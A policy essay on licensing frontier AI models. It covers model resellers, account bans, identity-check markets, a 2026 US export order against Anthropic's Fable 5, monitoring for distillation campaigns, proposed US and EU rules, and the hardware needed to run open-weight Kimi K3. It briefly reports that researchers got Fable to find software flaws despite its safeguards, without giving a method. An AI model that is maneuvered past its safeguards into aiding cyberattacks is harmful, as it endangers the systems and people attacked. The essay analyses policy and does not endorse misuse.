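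The researchers then requested eight models from each of three of the services. They checked the 24 combinations by fingerprinting, which involves sending chosen questions and comparing the style of the answers with that of known models. Eleven failed the check, and another three differed substantially from the official version. One Google model answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly when the researchers bought access from Google, and about 37% through the resellers.

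A failed test doesn't prove that the seller cheated, and three services may not represent the whole market. But the results suggest that counting resellers' customers overstates how many people get around the restrictions, because some of those customers are using a cheaper model sold under a famous name. This substitution also partly explains the low prices. Resellers can also save money by sharing one subscription among many customers. Another theory is that resellers make their profit by selling records of customers' conversations as training data, though IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* notes that nobody has confirmed this on a large scale.

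Buyers can also get an account of their own. In *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng found a seller who charged $80 a month for a basic paid account, plus $20 for the identity check. Such accounts are unreliable. One Chinese software founder told Cheng he had lost nearly 20 to bans and might spend his money on Google's models instead. Another buyer paid about $190 for an account that he never managed to open.

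So the bans do hinder users, mostly by wasting their time and making access less reliable. A hobbyist may not mind losing an account every few weeks, but a company whose product stops working whenever that happens has a strong reason to choose another model, and many good ones are now available.

### An order about nationality

Developers designed these restrictions themselves. In June 2026 the US government imposed one based on nationality, which lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a few partners working on cyber defence. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite those safeguards. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model.

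The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular items. The requirement applies from then on without any public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that matter to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

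The letter covered foreigners inside the United States because of an older concept in export law, the "deemed export". If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country. Companies that make weapons or advanced chips have long had to track which employees may see controlled technology. The June letter applied similar reasoning to everyone who used two commercial chatbots, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

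Mayer Brown considers several parts of this unprecedented. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS's website still carried older opinions that using software remotely is not an export. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

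The deadline was immediate, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everybody. Network addresses did not help, since someone connecting from Ohio might be Canadian. Identity checks had begun in April, but they covered only some users, and the documents would not always have shown citizenship.

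Nationality was even harder to check for business customers. One company's account may serve thousands of employees, and Anthropic doesn't know who they are. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many firms have also built the models into their own tools, which send requests automatically. If a hospital's software sends Fable a patient's notes to summarise, Anthropic receives the request from the hospital's server and can't tell whether a nurse from Ohio or a doctor from India will read the answer.

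With a few months' notice, Anthropic could have asked business customers to certify which employees were American, as defence contractors already do, and required individuals to show passports. Many lawful users would have been unable or unwilling to comply, but some Americans would have kept their access.

On 26 June a second letter let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos again and exempted their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The department had avoided the problem of checking each user's nationality by using a list of organisations instead, which is far easier to apply. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day, with a new filter against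 the Amazon technique and a promise to give officials earlier access to future models.

It is doubtful that the order prevented any harm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that other public models could find the same flaws. The company later tested eight such models, including a Chinese one, and all eight could reproduce the only working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though government researchers also judged the company's safeguards very strong. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who called it "cartoonish" to bar the British from models while arguing for chip sales to China. The AI critic Gary Marcus worried that the order would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home.

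### Keeping users out or catching them later

A developer can screen people before giving them an account, or monitor their use and close the account if something looks wrong. Closing an account doesn't recover the answers the user already has. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still using Claude, but MiniMax had already completed more than 13 million exchanges with the model and could keep the results. Someone planning a cyberattack may get all the help they need from a single conversation.

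Detecting users after they gain access works best against people who need a lot of output, though even their individual accounts may not stand out. In the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, 25,000 accounts made 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days. That is about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could exceed. Anthropic says it looks for groups of accounts that send similar prompts on a narrow set of subjects, and it shares technical clues with other developers and cloud companies. This method is unlikely to find a student in Shanghai who asks for help with her homework, because she resembles millions of permitted students. Missing her seems to do little harm, unless the purpose of the restriction is to deny the model to everyone in China.

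Monitoring users' behaviour also leads to mistakes. Anthropic says it has hundreds of millions of users. If its software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of 100 million innocent users, 10,000 people would be locked out. Even if it also caught all 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign, more than a quarter of the closures would be wrong. The people wrongly locked out would need a way to appeal, and their most convincing proof would probably be an identity document.

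Checking everyone's documents in advance would avoid some of these mistakes but would burden far more people. Every user would have to trust the developer, or a contractor, with a passport copy and a face scan. People without suitable documents would lose access. A journalist who hides her location from her government would have to attach her real name to her questions, and a leak or a court order could expose her.

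The checks also create a market in other people's identities. Cheng found resellers who recruit Indonesians to open and verify Claude accounts for buyers in China. A student who recruited about 20 people received a little over a dollar for each completed job, and the person who did the job got less than two dollars. Neither the student nor another worker Cheng interviewed knew who would use the accounts. In early November, an Indonesian publication counted 28 offers of help with Claude's identity checks from 16 online sellers. Some of the brokers had previously hired people in the same way to pass checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

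In such a case, both the selfie and the document are genuine. The check correctly confirms that a real Indonesian, who is allowed to use Claude, took part in it, but not who will use the account. If someone later uses the account for fraud or a cyberattack, investigators will first find the name of a person who earned a dollar or two and may not understand what she agreed to.

More frequent selfies would make lending an identity less convenient, but they would also inconvenience honest users. A developer could instead keep strict checks for its most dangerous models and leave the rest fairly open. Anthropic already does something like this with Mythos, which it offers only to organisations it has chosen. Examining a hundred organisations properly is much easier than examining a hundred million people, and a company on a short list has a lot to lose if it lends out its access. But everyone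 else goes without the model, including small firms and hospitals that may need it to find flaws in their own software.

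## What licensing can do once a model can be downloaded

A short list of approved organisations, like the one for Mythos, works because the model stays on servers that its developer controls. Nobody can keep such a list for Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July 2026 under a licence that lets people download, modify and run it themselves.

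### Where a licence can apply

A government can require permission at any of five points between a developer's first experiments and a user's answer.

| Point | Who would need permission | What it still controls once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, before or during training | Only the developer's next model |
| Release | The developer, before it offers or publishes the model | Nothing, for copies that people already have |
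| Hosting | Whoever runs the model for other people | Each host the government can reach |
| Sale | Companies that sell products built on the model | Sales in that country |
| Use | The person or company that uses the answers | Users the authorities can identify |

Only a few companies train leading models, so officials could examine each one properly at the training stage, whereas licensing the use of a model might involve millions of people. But a licence at the training stage has to work the first time, because a government can't take a file back from everyone who has copied it.

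### Approval before release in the United States

In December 2026 no American law required developers to get approval for a new model, though some behaved as if one did. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, President Trump called for voluntary government testing of unreleased models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Developers can submit a model up to 30 days before their first trusted partners receive it, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

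Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Officials reportedly cleared it for a wider launch in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. Its author repeated the argument in an article in the legal journal Lawfare about what the public still doesn't know (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

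The description fits a developer that needs the government's goodwill better than one willing to go to court. Just Security argues that judges would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme with no basis in statute. The Commerce Department did find a statute to use against Anthropic, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that export controls normally target defined uses, such as building a weapon.

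Officials reportedly finished the framework in August and have not published it, so a developer may not know whether its next model is covered. Tech Policy Press accepts that some of the tests should be secret, but suggests a public measure of computing power or capability so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

Three proposals in Congress would put approval, or something like it, into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, comes closest to an ordinary licence. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test the models.

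The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would intervene earlier. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before even the company's own staff use them. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, in effect a condition on training.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding safety standards. The bill's July version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development work over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

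The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary order an emergency halt almost as soon as it passed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as a power for "serious and immediate danger". Most of the bill's other measures would start after 18 months. Moonshot published the weights of K3 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, 100 days apart. At that pace, an open developer could release several more models before those measures began.

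A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, applies mainly to hosting. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the operator of a powerful AI system to slow it down or shut it off. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and operators that earned at least $500 million from offering the system to others in the previous year. A small company that sells access to a downloaded copy of K3 would earn far too little to be covered. The bill also would not cover someone who runs a copy in private, because they would not be offering it to anyone.

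California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as close to what other countries ask for, but neither state requires a permit. In any case, Moonshot is in Beijing and did not need the US government's permission to publish K3.

### The European Union's reach

The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, but it applies to any developer in the world that puts one on the European market. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the developer normally has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. Developers that publish a model's weights are exempt from some of the act's paperwork, but not from these duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand that a developer withdraw a model, and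 to fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output for use in the EU. If a firm in Mumbai uses K3 to rank job applicants for an employer in Munich, the act applies to the firm even if the model and the chips never enter Europe. A regulator can realistically enforce this by asking the employer how it chose its staff. That method doesn't work against a criminal in Mumbai who uses the same model to attack the employer's computers, because the criminal has no customer in Europe to question.

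Some developers may try to stay out of the European market. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes Europe, a company that builds the model into a product for sale there takes on the developer's duties. The Commission can therefore act against a business in Europe without having to make Moonshot comply. But neither the Commission nor the US government can recall a file from a private server.

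### The hardware needed to run K3

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and describes a format that uses 4 bits for each weight. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights take up

2.8 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. (The real figure is slightly higher, because the format adds a scaling factor for each small block of weights.) An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen of them, in two ordinary servers, have about 2.3 terabytes, which is enough for the weights and leaves room for the text the model is working on.

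The minimum depends on memory more than on speed. K3 divides most of its weights into groups called experts and uses only 16 of every 896 for each piece of text. The rest still have to be in memory, because the next piece may need different ones.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips with fast links between them, a setup that runs the model more efficiently. The table compares both numbers with the remote-access rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP and the clusters that Moonshot reportedly discussed renting in Europe to serve its users.

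| Purpose | Chips | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting K3 in memory | 16 H200s | 2% |
| Running it as Moonshot recommends | 64, if they are H200s | 8% |
| Serving the public | 8,000, if they are B200s | 2,400% |

A covered company could run 11 copies of K3 on the recommended number of chips, or 47 on the minimum, without its provider needing a licence. The threshold would make it very hard for that company to train K3's successor on rented chips, but would hardly affect its own use of K3. A group with no Chinese parent could rent as many chips as it liked, because the rule doesn't apply to it.

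A user could also buy the machines. Even in China, where a server with eight H200s recently cost more than $900,000, two would cost a little under $2 million. That is too much for a hobbyist, but not for a mid-sized company or a successful criminal group. Two servers draw about 20 kilowatts, so an investigator wouldn't find them by looking for new substations.

Most users don't need their own chips, because they can pay someone else to run the model. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens (short words or parts of words) of K3's output.

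### How far open models trail

Supporters of licensing can reply that the most capable models still can't be downloaded. Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In Moonshot's own evaluation, K3 consistently beat the other models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In July 2026, the best downloadable model was therefore about one release behind the best models. Officials reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 on 8 July, and K3, which is somewhat weaker, was free to download 19 days later.

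By 3 December K3.1 Pro led the open models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best closed models were still some months ahead.

A few months can matter a lot to a company that competes on quality, but many users accept lower quality. According to War on the Rocks' *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026), Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% at the end of 2025, and most of the popular Chinese models are open.

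If an attack needs a model as capable as Fable 5, a licence that restricts Fable 5 helps prevent misuse only until an open model reaches that level. After that, attackers can use the open model, however far ahead the newest closed models are. That lead may still help defenders, if they can use the better model to find and fix flaws first.

Licensing could also slow the development of open models, to the extent that their developers train them on the answers of closed ones. If Moonshot built K3 partly in this way, as American officials allege, restricting a new closed model to a few trusted partners for longer would give Moonshot less to copy, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much less.

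### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can also try to make the weights less dangerous. TNW reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than the old one. The removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Much of the remaining gain probably came from general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without spoiling the product. The method may work better for subjects that overlap less with ordinary work, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. But someone with the weights could train the model on the missing material at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.

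Still, unlike most safeguards, removing material from the training data affects every copy of a model, at least until someone puts the material back. Anthropic's new filter against the Amazon technique runs on Anthropic's servers, so it would protect nobody if Fable's weights were public. A government that licensed the release of open weights would probably have to rely on conditions like removal, which apply to every copy.

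### Hosts, businesses and downloads

Private copies are hard for regulators to reach, but many people use open models through a hosting company, which usually has an address and a bank account that regulators can reach. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that misuse is often best addressed through the firms that provide access, and that governments should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) is less dismissive of export controls, but argues that they can work only at the right chokepoints once a model's weights have been released.

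Lawfare describes proposals in Washington to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

Large American cloud companies would probably comply quickly with a ban on hosting K3, because they have far more to lose than K3 earns them. Sanctions might deter some foreign hosts as well. But hospitals, universities and start-ups that use the model lawfully would lose a convenient way to run it, while someone planning a crime could keep a private copy. Making hosts liable for particular harms would be more precise. For example, a host could owe damages if it ignored repeated warnings about a customer's attacks, but not if it acted on them.

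Governments could also control downloads. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check who each recipient is, which would end open access. The checks would have to cover every copy, since one permitted recipient could pass the file to anyone.

Licensing also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections. When a government licenses speech, American courts usually want clear standards, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. An unpublished framework does not guarantee developers any of these.

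### Which aims survive

Licensing can still make developers test their models before releasing them. The most capable models still appear first on the servers of a few American companies, which have too much at stake to defy a clear law. Suppose an open developer needs four months to match a new closed model. If the licence gives hospitals, banks and software makers access at the start, they have four months to fix the flaws the model finds before an attacker can run an equal one at home. A 30-day review becomes less useful as that gap shrinks.

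A licence is also a reasonable way to control commercial use. Europe can fine a company that sells a dangerous product built on K3, and any government can hold companies that host the model in its territory responsible, whoever trained it. Limits on chips also help at very large scale, because a company needs thousands of chips to serve K3 to millions of people.

Once an open model has a capability, licensing can't keep it from small, determined groups, because they can run the model on two servers without a licence. A government can prevent this only by acting before the model is published, and for the best open models of 2026, the government with that power is China's. American approval rules, however strict, can't substitute for Chinese ones. Denying advanced AI to China as a whole is even less realistic when Chinese developers make the leading open models, although a shortage of chips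 can still limit how widely China uses them.

American developers publish weights too, and Washington can stop them. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have to reduce risks as other developers do. That seems right, and there is a case for going further with the few open models that would be the first to offer a dangerous capability. Officials who approve a hosted model by mistake can order its developer to switch it off, but they can't recall published weights, so they should review these models before publication and consider how they could be modified later. A long review of a model that adds little to what people can already download would mostly send users to Moonshot.
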